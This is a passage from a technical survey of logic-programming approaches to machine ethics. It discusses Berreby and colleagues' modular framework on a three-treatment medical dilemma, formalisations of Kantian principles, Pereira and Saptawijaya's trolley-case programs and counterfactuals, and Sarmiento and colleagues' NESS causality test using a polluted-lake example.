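In *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a French journal version from 2018, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia report that running the models one after another was also 8 to 14 times faster on their examples than running them as a single program. The grounder can use the earlier models' conclusions to skip instances of the later rules.

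### The three treatments

The patients have a disease that is harrowing and difficult to live with. The doctor knows what each treatment would do to a group of 100:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients who die. The simulation of Gamma therefore takes three steps:

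1. At time 0, the doctor gives the treatment.
2. At time 1, it cures 20 patients, kills 30 and leaves 20 unchanged.
3. At time 2, the deaths lead to 30 more cures.

In the causal model, all these events are consequences of giving Gamma, and the 30 later cures are consequences of the deaths. Under Alpha and Beta, the deaths have no further consequences.

The 2017 program has no event for the transplants, so it simply states that killing a number of patients in the Gamma group has a positive impact on the same number of others. In the journal version, Berreby and colleagues derive the figures from a more detailed story. The disease has six variants, which the doctor cannot tell apart, and each treatment cures some variants and kills patients with others. The program divides the patients into 20 groups of five and works out who can donate a liver to whom, using priority rules so that no liver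 goes to two recipients. This version produces the same totals but requires the designer to write considerably more.

### How the program weighs cures against deaths

In the main version of the example, the doctor's theory of the good contains a single value, helpfulness. The designer states that curing displays helpfulness, that killing displays its opposite, and that leaving a patient unchanged does neither. The program then gives each event a weight:

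weight of an event = Σ good (people affected × group weight × value weight) − Σ bad (people affected × group weight × value weight)

The total for an action is the sum of the weights of its consequences. A designer can, for example, use group weights to count saving children for more than saving adults, and value weights to make helpfulness matter more than politeness. All weights in the medical example are 1, so the totals are 15 − 20 = −5 for Alpha, 30 − 25 = 5 for Beta and 50 − 30 = 20 for Gamma.

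These numbers are based on the assumption that one cure makes up for one death, which is questionable for a disease that patients can live with. If a death instead counts w times as much as a cure, the totals are 15 − 20w for Alpha, 30 − 25w for Beta and 50 − 30w for Gamma. Gamma's total is the highest if w is below 3.5, Alpha's is the highest if w is above 3.5, and Beta's is never the highest. A designer could introduce such a weight by adding a second value that only killing violates, but the framework doesn't specify how large the weight should be.

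The designer also supplies the judgment that curing is helpful. Berreby and colleagues' program needs moral labels, as do the programs they criticised, but it attaches them to kinds of event instead of particular actions, so one label for curing covers all three treatments.

### The rules and their verdicts

Here are the rules for three of the principles and for two conditions of the doctrine of double effect, with the references to times and simulations left out:

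```
imp(actUti, A1) :- weightAct(A1, N1), weightAct(A2, N2), N1 < N2.
imp(leastBad, A1) :- worstCons(A1, E1), worstCons(A2, E2),
                     worse(E1, E2), A1 != A2.
imp(kant, A) :- cons(A, E), effect(E, involves(X)), not aim(A, E).
imp(dde1, A) :- act(A), bad(A, X, M).
imp(dde2, A) :- cons(A, E1), cons(E1, E2), bad(E1, X1, M1), good(E2, X2, M2).
```

"imp" means impermissible, "weightAct" gives an action's total, and "cons(A, E)" means that E is a consequence of A. Under every principle, an action is permissible unless the program shows it to be impermissible. The table gives the published verdicts, where "yes" means permissible.

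| Principle | An action is impermissible if | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | It has bad consequences and no good ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Least bad consequence | Its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst | Yes | No | No |
| Benefits versus costs | Its total is negative | No | Yes | Yes |
| Act utilitarianism | Another action has a higher total | No | No | Yes |
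| Rule utilitarianism | It falls under a general rule whose total is negative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code of conduct | It causes a killing | No | No | No |
| Kantian formula | It causes an event that involves people and is not its aim | No | No | No |
| Double effect | It is bad in itself, has a bad effect that leads to a good one, or has a negative total | No | Yes | No |

Most of these verdicts follow from the totals, but some depend on how the designer describes the case. Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha only because the designer has placed all three treatments under one rule, "uncertain cures". The rule's total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so Gamma's good results outweigh Alpha's bad ones. If each treatment had its own rule, rule utilitarianism would not permit Alpha.

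The principle of least bad consequence depends on how the action model divides up events. The 2017 program treats Alpha's 20 deaths as a single event with a weight of −20, which is better than Beta's −25 and Gamma's −30. The journal version records deaths in groups of five. If the 2017 rule were applied to those events, every treatment would have the same worst consequence, five deaths, and all three would be permitted, even though the total deaths under each treatment would be unchanged. This is awkward for a framework meant to keep ethics out of the action model, because a choice that looks purely technical changes a moral verdict.

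Double effect permits only Beta. Alpha's total is negative, so there is no proportionate reason for the deaths. Gamma's total is positive, but 30 of its cures come from the deaths. Ruling out Gamma agrees well with the usual reading of the doctrine, since Gamma would cure only 20 patients without the transplants and so is worthwhile only because of the deaths.

The rule forbids more than the doctrine of double effect does, however. The program treats any bad event that leads to a good one as a means, and any means as intended, instead of representing the agent's intentions separately. Suppose that the deaths under Beta prompted an investigation that later saved one person. Because a bad event would then have led to a good one, the program would reject Beta, which it otherwise permits, even though nobody had planned the deaths or relied on them. Berreby and colleagues list an explicit account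 of intention as future work. The program handles this small case easily, but checking double effect can take a great deal of computation for longer plans.

### Replacing helpfulness with the right to life

To test whether the models are interchangeable, Berreby and colleagues replace helpfulness with a right to life. They draw on Robert Nozick's idea of a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the good to be maximised is that nobody's rights are violated. The designer declares the right and states that killing violates it. The action model, the causal model and the principles stay the same. Two general rules, simplified here, determine what is good or bad:

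```
bad(E, X, R) :- involves(E, X), violates(E, R), right(R).
good(E, X, R) :- involves(E, X), not violates(E, R), right(R).
```

The second rule uses negation as failure to count every event that involves people and does not violate the right as good. Leaving a patient unchanged was neutral under helpfulness, but is now as good as a cure. The totals are therefore:

- Alpha: 15 cured + 65 unchanged − 20 killed = 60
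- Beta: 30 cured + 45 unchanged − 25 killed = 50
- Gamma: 50 cured + 20 unchanged − 30 killed = 40

Act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha instead of only Gamma. The benefits-versus-costs principle and the principle of double effect now permit Alpha too, because its total is no longer negative. The other 20 of the 24 verdicts stay the same.

The experiment supports the claim that designers can exchange the models, since a few lines are enough to reverse the verdict of act utilitarianism. But the reversal depends on counting every non-violation as good. With 100 patients and k deaths, the total is (100 − k) − k = 100 − 2k, so cures do not affect it. A placebo that left all 100 patients ill would score 100 and beat every treatment. Under helpfulness it would score 0, which beats Alpha but not Beta or Gamma.

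A designer could just as reasonably count violations as bad and everything else as neutral. The totals would then be −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism would still choose Alpha, but benefits versus costs and double effect would reject all three treatments. Both versions express respect for the right to life, and that phrase does not determine which one a designer should use.

Berreby and colleagues say that designers can also combine values and rights. If helpfulness and the right to life both have a weight of 1, the totals are 55 for Alpha, 55 for Beta and 60 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism again selects Gamma. If the weight of the right to life is raised above 1.25, it selects Alpha. A doctor who cared about both would need to set their relative weights precisely, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify 1.2 over 1.3.

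### What the Kantian rule forbids

The Kantian rule rejects all three treatments under either theory of the good. It is meant to express Kant's demand that people treat humanity "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". The designer states that the aim of each treatment is to cure. The program then rejects any treatment with a consequence that involves people and is not a cure, and all three treatments have such consequences.

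The deaths alone would be enough for this verdict, but so would the patients left unchanged, because the program counts them as involved too. A treatment that cured 99 of 100 patients and did nothing for the other would be impermissible, and so would a harmless placebo. Under this rule, a doctor could hardly ever treat a large group. Berreby and colleagues note that their translation of the philosophical principles into logic is only one of many possible translations.

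The main problem is that affecting people differs from using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* discusses a pilot who bombs enemy combatants and foresees harm to bystanders. On one account, the pilot does not treat the bystanders as means, because the pilot does not intentionally do anything to them in order to achieve a goal. The pilot may still be acting wrongly, but a different principle would have to explain why.

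Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, formalise the same demand and treat this difference more carefully. In their model, an action treats someone as an end if one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. They offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under the narrow definition, something that affects the person must be a but-for cause of one of the agent's goals, meaning the goal would not have come about without it. Under the broad definition, it is enough that a direct consequence of the action affects the person. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

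Suppose a designer applies this to the three treatments, with the cures as goals, and records that only cures and deaths affect patients. The narrow definition permits Alpha and Beta, since no cure depends on a death. It forbids Gamma because the donors' deaths contribute to cures that do not benefit them. This matches the common intuition about Gamma much better than rejecting all three treatments would. The broad definition forbids all three because of the deaths, but it would permit the placebo, which affects nobody.

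Even under the narrow definition, the verdict depends on the specification. If the designer also records that receiving a treatment affects every patient, those who die under Alpha or Beta count as means too, because giving the treatment produces the cures. Both treatments then become impermissible.

Lindner and Bentzen also ask whether a person benefits from the agent's goals, whereas Berreby and colleagues ask whether each event is itself an aim. Lindner and Bentzen permit amputating a leg to save the patient's life, because the patient is harmed but also benefits from the goal. The rule of Berreby and colleagues would forbid the amputation if the program represented the loss of the leg as a separate event that was not an aim.

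Lindner and Bentzen's principle can be surprisingly strict. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Everyone benefits, but under the principle Bob acts impermissibly because Alice's happiness is not one of his goals. By the same reasoning, a taxi passenger must include the driver's earnings among the goals of the journey.

None of these rules mentions consent. A doctor would normally ask whether the patients had agreed to an experimental treatment and whether the donors had agreed to donate. The encyclopedia describes a proposal that people who give voluntary, informed consent are not merely being used, though it gives possible counterexamples, such as a poor mother who agrees to become a rich man's slave so that he will pay for her children's education. To include consent, a designer would have to represent what each patient knew and agreed to,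 which the medical program does not do.

### Testing maxims instead of effects

Kant also stated his principle as the formula of universal law, which tells people to act only on maxims that they can will everyone to follow. Ganascia's Kantian program used a form of this idea to rule out lying. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns the formula into a general test for maxims of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". The test assumes that the agent acts on the maxim in a world where everyone with the same purpose does the same. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

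In Olson's first example, Karli wants to get travel money from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The proof runs as follows:

1. Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Someone other than Karli also wants travel money, so someone makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes such promises.
3. A promise to repay brings in money only if the listener believes it, so Karli's promise does not bring in money.
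4. By acting on the maxim, Karli assumes that the promise does bring in money, which is a contradiction.

The test has no premise that lying or false promising is wrong, which is an advantage over the code of conduct in the medical program. It also includes the purpose of an action, so it can distinguish a murderer with a knife from a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life, since cutting still saves lives if every surgeon does it.

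However, the proof depends heavily on its factual premises. The premise in step 2 implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys trust everywhere. Karli's own false promise is therefore enough to make Jan disbelieve it, so the contradiction arises without the universal law, even if nobody else follows the maxim. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few". The other two examples, on murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone, do depend on what everyone else does.

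*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses the weaker and more plausible premise that if everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody believes it. Singh added the universal law as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation in the proof assistant Isabelle, which can search for proofs and counterexamples automatically. With suitable definitions, the system proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, because only a lie requires someone to believe it.

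Singh also returns to the murderer at the door and reaches the opposite verdict from Ganascia's Kantian program. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Singh assumes that the murderer hides the plan to kill, so the person who answers the door is lying to a liar. The system proves that this lie is permissible. Singh presents the result as an implementation of Korsgaard's argument, but according to a comment in the code, the proof does not use the assumptions about what people would believe. Those assumptions are too weak to yield a prohibition, so the permission does not depend on the reasoning meant to justify it.

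In the medical case, a universal-law test would also require someone to choose the maxim. "I will give Gamma in order to cure patients" would probably pass. The same action could be described as "I will use patients who die under my treatment as a source of organs for the others", which might fail if the designer added the premise that patients would avoid doctors who did this. Singh and Olson both consider this choice of description a serious limitation. Singh's maxims include the circumstances of the action, so a person can escape a prohibition by adding an irrelevant detail such as "when my name is John Doe". Olson leaves circumstances out for this reason, but concedes that a murder might still pass if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells.

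### Mistakes that a program does not report

The printed rules for double effect contain another kind of fault. The third condition is supposed to reject any action that fails the principle of benefits versus costs. In simplified form, the two rules are:

```
imp(benCosts, A) :- weightAct(A, N), N < 0.
imp(dde3, A) :- imp(benefitsCosts, A).
```

The first rule uses the name "benCosts" for the principle, but the second uses "benefitsCosts". A solver treats these as unrelated names. No rule derives imp(benefitsCosts, A), so no action violates the third condition. The rule for permission requires "not imp(dde3, A)", which is always true under negation as failure. The program still runs and produces verdicts, but the third condition has no effect on them.

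With helpfulness as the only value, the printed rules would therefore permit Alpha. They would even permit a treatment that killed all 100 patients and cured nobody, because in this program giving the treatment is not bad in itself and the deaths would not lead to any good effect.

The published table correctly shows Alpha as impermissible, so the code that produced it must have differed from the printed listing. Berreby and colleagues provide the full source in an online repository, which may not contain the mistake. The mistake is probably a slip in preparing the paper, but it was easy to make and is hard to see, even though the rules are short and readable.

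The printed rules for rule utilitarianism have a less visible fault. The program first records the total for each action under a rule, but each record contains only the rule and the number, not the action's name. Since an answer set is a set, identical records become one. Suppose three treatments have totals of −5, −5 and 8. The correct sum is −2, which would make all three impermissible. The program would record −5 only once, obtain a sum of 3 and permit all three. The medical example does not reveal this fault because its three totals are different.

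Both faults lead the framework to permit an action, which is its default. A designer could reverse this default and permit an action only if the program derives that it passes each condition. The wrong name would then have made double effect reject every treatment, including Beta, and somebody would probably have noticed. The reversed default is safer, but a missing fact could block a harmless action.

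Another remedy is to test each condition on a case that only this condition should reject. Alpha is such a case for the third condition of double effect, and running the printed rules on it would have exposed the wrong name. Singh applies a similar method on a larger scale, testing for eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, including that obligations never contradict each other. Singh's system has all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy has two, and the underlying logic without any Kantian axiom has none. Singh used these tests while building the system, so its perfect score is not independent evidence that it is faithful to Kant, but the tests make it much harder for a condition to stop working unnoticed.

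## Trolley cases and a polluted lake as tests of what an agent caused

Trolley cases are harder for a program than the medical example, where it was easy to trace which deaths came from which treatment. To apply double effect to a trolley case, the program has to work out whether a death helps to bring about the rescue. Pereira and Saptawijaya made an early attempt at this in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), using logic programs for six versions of the trolley problem.

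### Assuming a decision and deriving its consequences

The programs rely on abduction, in which a solver assumes statements it cannot derive and checks whether they lead to a given conclusion. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, illustrate this with a library that closes at weekends, and on weekdays if a strike or a renovation keeps the librarians away. The solver finds three explanations for the closure: a weekend, a weekday strike or a weekday renovation. An integrity constraint forbids a combination of statements. If the city allows renovations only at weekends, adding that rule as a constraint eliminates the weekday renovation.

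In a moral program, the assumptions are decisions rather than explanations. The solver assumes each available decision and derives its consequences. It rules out decisions that violate integrity constraints, then uses preferences to choose among the remaining outcomes.

In the footbridge program, Ian can watch the trolley or shove something heavy in front of it. Pereira and Saptawijaya put a rock next to him as well as a man called John, to see whether the program would pick the harmless option. With shortened names, the main rules are these:

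```
near(john).   human(john).    heavy(john).
near(rock).   object(rock).   heavy(rock).
ending(five_die) :- watch.
on_track(X) :- shove(X).
stops(X) :- on_track(X), heavy(X).
kill(1) :- on_track(X), human(X).
kill(0) :- on_track(X), object(X).
ending(saved, intended(N)) :- human(X), stops(X), kill(N).
ending(saved, unintended(N)) :- object(X), stops(X), kill(N).
:- ending(saved, intended(N)).
```

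A rule with nothing before ":-" is an integrity constraint, so the last line rejects any answer set in which an intended killing saves the five. Ian has three possible decisions:

- If he watches, five people die.
- If he shoves John, John's body stops the trolley and John dies. Because a human stopped the trolley, the program records the killing as intended, and the constraint rejects the decision.
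- If he shoves the rock, the five survive and nobody dies.

A preference rule then discards any decision that lets N people die if another remaining decision saves the five with fewer than N deaths. Ian should therefore shove the rock. If only John is nearby, the constraint has already removed the decision to shove him, so watching is the only decision left and the program never compares five lives with one.

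The table gives the results for all six cases when the agent has no harmless alternative. The last column shows the judgments most people make, as John Mikhail summarised them in 2007.

| Case | What happens if the agent acts | Program's choice | Most people's view of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley turns onto a side track and kills a man there | Act | Permissible |
| Footbridge | The agent shoves a heavy man, whose body stops the trolley | Watch | Impermissible |
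| Loop track | The trolley turns onto a side track that leads back to the five, but a heavy man's body slows it | Watch | Impermissible |
| Man in front | A heavy object on the side track slows the trolley, which kills a man standing in front of the object | Act | Permissible |
| Drop man | A switch drops a heavy man from a footbridge, and his body stops the trolley | Watch | Impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | A switch makes a footbridge collapse, which stops the trolley and kills a man on the bridge | Act | Permissible |

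The programs match people's judgments in every case, but this is weak evidence for the method, because Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote each program to reproduce those judgments. The match is also inexact. People judged that the bystander is permitted to throw the switch, but the program discards the option of watching, which in effect makes throwing the switch obligatory.

The preference rule runs into a problem in another version of the footbridge case, where either John or the rock is near Ian and the program leaves open which. The solver then produces answer sets for both situations. The general preference rule would discard watching even when only John is there, because shoving the rock has a better ending, although in that situation there is no rock to shove. Pereira and Saptawijaya instead use a special rule that discards watching only when the rock is near. This gives the right results,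 but the rule applies only to the rock and would not help with any other case.

### Changing the principle to triple effect

Many philosophers disagree with the majority view of the loop track and think the agent may divert the trolley. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect supports them by distinguishing an action done in order to cause a harm from one done because the harm will occur. Turning the trolley away from the five creates a new threat, because the loop track leads back to them. The agent goes ahead because the man's body will remove that threat, but need not intend the trolley to hit him. If the loop were empty and the agent shoved a man onto it, the agent would be acting in order to have the trolley hit him, which both doctrines forbid.

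Pereira and Saptawijaya implement the change by redefining intentional killing in a single rule. In their program for this case, the trolley can hit either a man who was already on the track or a man the agent put there. Only the second now counts as intentional killing, so the program diverts the trolley if the man is already there and does nothing if the loop is empty.

Changing principles with a single rule is convenient, but the rule depends on the two endings, which the designers introduced for this purpose. The program distinguishes "because" from "in order to" by checking whether the agent performed an extra action to put the man on the track. This is a reasonable sign of intention, but it misses an agent who diverts a trolley towards a man already on the track in order to kill him.

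### Storing results with tabling

A solver that derives the consequences of many decisions often has to answer the same question more than once. Tabling avoids this by storing each question with its answers. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe TABDUAL, a system that does this for abduction. But an abductive answer depends on assumptions, which may conflict with what the agent assumes later. In the library example, the system could store two explanations for the closure, the weekend and a weekday strike. If it later had to explain the closure on a Tuesday, it could reuse the strike but would have to reject the weekend.

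A story about a robot shows how this works with moral rules. The robot has to rescue a princess from a castle by fighting one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. The designer assigns a survival value of 0.4 to fighting the spider and 0.7 to fighting the ninja, and the robot counts a fight as survivable if the value is above 0.6. Its rule is to choose a survivable fight, so it decides to fight the ninja, and the system stores this answer. The princess then forbids it to kill humans. This conflicts with the stored answer, and no other fight is survivable, so the robot gives up. Finally, she adds a rule that it must save her whatever the risk, so it fights the spider and dies.

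In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira relate these techniques to a psychological theory that people judge partly by quick intuition and partly by slow reasoning. They compare tabling, which looks up a stored answer, to an intuitive response. Integrity constraints correspond to the intuitive rejection of harmful means, and preferences to a deliberate calculation of benefits. The comparison with tabling is plausible because the system skips the reasoning, but the one with constraints is less convincing. The footbridge program has to derive that John's body stops the trolley before it can reject shoving him, so the constraint requires much the same reasoning as the preference.

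### From labelled killings to counterfactuals

Berreby and colleagues were criticizing these trolley programs when they objected that the programmer was doing the moral reasoning and had to write a new program for each dilemma. The constraint only checks a label marking whether a killing is intended. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira confirm that they modelled each trolley case individually.

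The objection clearly applies to the bystander program, where a rule states that turning the trolley saves the five with an unintended killing. It is slightly unfair to the other five programs, which all use essentially the same two rules. Under these rules, a killing is intended if a human stops or slows the trolley and unintended if an object does. This is a crude test of whether a person's body serves as the means, and it only works for runaway vehicles. It could not detect that treatment Gamma uses dead patients as a source of organs, because that case involves no trolley.

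Saptawijaya and Pereira's later system, QUALM, replaces the labels with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose an agent acts to achieve a goal and the action also causes harm. If the agent would have missed the goal had the harm not occurred, the harm is a means and the action is impermissible under double effect. Otherwise, the harm is a side effect.

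To evaluate a counterfactual, the system follows a procedure proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It first works out the background circumstances by abduction, then changes the event in question while leaving everything else in place, and finally derives what follows. The main example is a loop track on a foggy day, when the agent cannot see that the side track leads back to the five. In simplified form, the program is:

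```
on_side_track :- divert.
hit(X) :- on_side_track, standing_there(X).
saved :- straight, on_side_track.
saved :- loop, hit(X), heavy(X).
straight :- foggy.
loop :- not foggy.
foggy.   standing_there(man).   heavy(man).
```

The agent diverts the trolley, which hits the man. To test whether the collision is a means of saving the five, the system makes hit(man) false and keeps everything else the same. The trolley is still on the side track, and the program treats that track as straight because of the fog, so the first rule for "saved" still applies. The five would have survived without the collision, so it is a side effect.

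When the fog lifts, the system removes the fact "foggy" and now represents the track as a loop, which it was all along. On a loop, the five are safe only if the trolley hits somebody heavy. When the system again makes hit(man) false, it can no longer derive "saved", so the collision is a means and diverting the trolley is impermissible. The verdict changes because the agent's knowledge has changed, so the agent can defend its earlier decision by pointing out what it knew at the time.

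This answers an important part of the objection. No rule in the program labels the collision as intended, and changing a single fact lets the same program cover both kinds of track. A designer still has to write new rules about pushing and falling to cover the footbridge, but these would be physical rules, not moral ones. The check is simple here because there is only one action and one harmful effect. Checking every effect of a long plan can take far more computation.

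The designer still has to choose which event to test, and that choice can decide the verdict. The program tests the collision and does not mention the man's death. A designer could instead add a rule that anyone the trolley hits dies, and then test whether the five would have survived if the man had not died. They would have, because his body would have stopped the trolley even if he had somehow lived. This version of the test treats the death as a side effect even on the footbridge, so it permits Ian to shove John. Testing the collision gives the expected verdict, and one can reasonably say that being hit by a trolley is already a serious harm, but the general form of the test does not require a designer to describe the harm this way.

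An extension of the same example raises another difficulty. The man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. Saptawijaya and Pereira state that the five would not have been saved if the trolley had not hit this man, so hitting him is a means. They then use the doctrine of triple effect to excuse the agent. Under the printed rules, however, the collision with the man is a side effect, and the agent doesn't need an excuse. The cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself, so if the system makes it false that the trolley hits the man, the trolley still hits the cart and the five survive.

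By the same test, hitting the cart was not necessary either, because the program also treats the man as heavy enough to stop the trolley. So neither collision was necessary for the rescue, although at least one of them was needed to stop the trolley.

### Two factories and one lake

The test that fails here is a form of the but-for test, which courts often use. Lindner and Bentzen's narrow definition of treating someone as a means also relies on it. Under the but-for test, an event counts as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where more than one event would have been enough to produce the outcome.

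Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, examine this problem with a story about a polluted lake. A village gets its drinking water from a river that flows out of the lake, and its water plant works only if pollution is below a threshold. One factory by the lake makes internet-connected speakers, and another makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's wastewater is normally treated, but the treatment plant is broken. Each factory alone discharges enough wastewater to raise pollution to the threshold and stop the water plant from working. The story has two versions, and the village loses its water in both. In one, the speaker factory starts production a few hours before the medicine factory. In the other, they start at the same time.

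Under the but-for test, neither factory caused the harm in either version. Either factory alone would have polluted the lake enough to cut off the water, so neither was necessary. An ethical program that relied on this test would count both decisions to start production as harmless to the village.

Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s for lawsuits over injuries. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. A condition can therefore be a cause even if the outcome could have happened without it.

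When the factories start together, there are two such sets. One contains only the speaker factory's wastewater. The other contains the medicine factory's wastewater and the broken treatment plant, and needs both. The test therefore counts both factories and the breakdown as causes.

The version with the delay is harder, because the medicine factory's wastewater also reaches the lake in the end. What matters is whether it changed anything. Sarmiento and colleagues distinguish the effects that an event normally has from its actual effects, which are only the things it made true that were not true already. An event at time t is a direct cause of a statement's being true at a later time if three conditions hold:

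1. The statement was false at time t.
2. The event made it true.
3. It stayed true from then until the later time.

Longer chains link these steps. If an event makes a statement true and that statement triggers another event, the first event is also a cause of whatever the triggered event brings about. The tracing stops at an agent's action, because it depends on a choice. The two versions run as follows:

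| Time | Both start together | Speaker factory starts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both factories start production | The speaker factory starts production |
| 1 | Wastewater raises the pollution to the threshold | Wastewater raises the pollution to the threshold, and the medicine factory starts production |
| 2 | The water plant fails | The water plant fails, and more wastewater enters the lake |
| 3 | The village has no water | The village has no water |

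In the right-hand column, the pollution has already reached the threshold when the medicine factory's wastewater arrives at time 2. That discharge therefore has no actual effect on whether the water plant can work. This breaks the causal chain from the medicine factory to the village, so only the speaker factory caused the harm.

The earlier rules of Berreby and colleagues would wrongly count the medicine factory as a cause even if its wastewater reached the lake after the water plant had failed. The rules treat a statement as a consequence of an event if the event normally makes it true and it holds afterwards, even if it already held before. They also leave times out of the causal links.

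| Test | Both start together | Speaker factory starts first |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Berreby and colleagues' causal links | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| NESS | Both are causes | Only the speaker factory is a cause |

An earlier event does not always prevent a later one from counting as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues also describe an electric circuit with a person strapped to electrodes, in which current flows if the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. One person opens switch 1 and another closes switch 2. A moment later, a third person closes switch 3 just as a fourth turns on the power. Under the NESS test, closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power all count as causes of the current. Switch 2 was closed before switch 3, but no current could flow until the power came on, and by then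 both were closed. The lake is different because the first discharge had brought the pollution to the threshold before the second arrived.

### What the lake model leaves to its designer

The NESS results match most people's intuitions about the lake, but they depend on how the designer divides time into steps. If each step lasted a full day, two factories that started a few hours apart would start in the same step, and the medicine factory would become a cause. The designer also recorded only whether the pollution reached the threshold, so the program cannot represent that the second discharge doubles the pollution, which might leave the village without water for longer.

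The NESS test seems better than the but-for test for saying afterwards who brought about a harm, but it is not obvious that an agent should use the same list of causes when it decides what to do. Suppose the agent running the medicine factory knows that the speaker factory is about to start at the same moment. Starting production will save patients, and the village will lose its water either way. A utilitarian who considers what difference the decision makes would start production, and the but-for test captures this reasoning well. The NESS test makes the agent a cause of the harm, so a program that added up everything an action causes would count the village's loss against starting production.

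Sarmiento and colleagues would leave part of this question to the ethical principles. Following Wright, they separate the factual question of what caused an injury from the question of who is responsible for it. It may matter morally that one factory makes medicines, that the other employs many of the villagers or that only one has permission to discharge wastewater, but these facts don't affect what caused the pollution.

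This separation is also why Sarmiento and colleagues reject the leading alternative, Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation. That definition can also identify the speaker factory as the cause when that factory starts first. To apply it, one holds fixed the fact that the medicine factory's wastewater did not bring the pollution up to the threshold, and then considers what would have happened without the speaker factory. The village would have kept its water, so the speaker factory is a cause. But if the speaker factory had stayed closed, the medicine factory's wastewater would have brought the pollution up to the threshold. Sarmiento and colleagues think a factual inquiry should not rely on such an impossible situation. Halpern has acknowledged the oddity in a lecture, but added that he and others had tried many other definitions. The NESS test avoids the problem because it uses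 only what actually happened.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sarmiento and colleagues translated their definition into ASP. Slightly simplified, the central rules are:

```
starts(E, F, T) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), not holds(F, T).
direct(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) :- starts(E, F, T).
direct(C, h(F,T+1)) :- direct(C, h(F,T)), holds(F, T+1).
ness(C, X) :- direct(C, X).
ness(C, X) :- actual(C, D), ness(D, X).
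actual(C, o(E,T)) :- automatic(E), occurs(E, T),
                     trigger(E, G), ness(C, h(G,T)).
```

Here "o(E,T)" means that event E occurs at time T, and "h(F,T)" means that F is true at time T. The condition "not holds(F, T)" in the first rule excludes the medicine factory's late discharge. The third rule carries a cause forward as long as its effect lasts, and the last two build longer chains. Further rules handle triggers that combine several conditions with "and" or "or". None of these rules is specific to lakes or factories, so a designer can reuse them for another case by describing only its events.

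Three theorems state that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program reports only causes that meet the definition and reports all of them. The theorems cover direct causes, causes that work through a chain, and causes of events. At least for the causal rules, they rule out the kind of mismatch between text and code found in some of the earlier programs.

The guarantee applies only if the designer writes each trigger as a list of alternatives, each a combination of simple conditions, with no alternative that implies another. For example, a designer might write that wastewater enters the lake if there is speaker wastewater, or if there is speaker wastewater and it is raining. The second alternative is redundant, and under the definition the rain is not a cause. But the program would still follow that alternative and report whatever brought the rain as a cause of the pollution.

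The theorems also assume a world without chance, in which time passes in separate steps. They guarantee only that the program agrees with the definition. They don't establish whether the designer has described the lake correctly, whether the NESS test is the right account of causation, or how long the solver will take.

### Pulling a lever and killing a person

Many programs avoid these questions about causation by writing the final harm as a direct effect of the action. In the switch case, a designer might simply state that pulling the lever kills the person on the side track and that doing nothing kills the five. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that this can change the moral verdict by accident. Compare two descriptions of pulling the lever:

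```
effect(pull, dead(one_person)).
effect(pull, on(trolley, side_track)).
```

A program usually checks an action's direct effects to test the first condition of double effect, that the action is not bad in itself. With the first line, the death is a direct effect of pulling the lever, so pulling it is bad in itself, much like shooting the person. The program therefore rejects the action before counting the five lives, although double effect is supposed to permit it. If doing nothing also has deaths as a direct effect, the program rejects both options. With the second line, the direct effect of pulling the lever is only that a trolley moves, and the death is a later consequence.

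Another shortcut is to compare the situations before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. This keeps the action itself neutral but can make the agent responsible for what other people do. If a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the trolley arrives, that death still counts as caused by whoever pulled the lever.

Berreby and colleagues (2015) instead model how the trolley moves. They divide the tracks into numbered sections. The trolley starts on section 0 of the main track, the five people are on section 4, and one person is on section 3 of the side track. An onlooker stands on a bridge. At each time step, the trolley moves to the next section. If people are there, it crashes into them and stops, and such a crash is the only event in the model that kills anyone.

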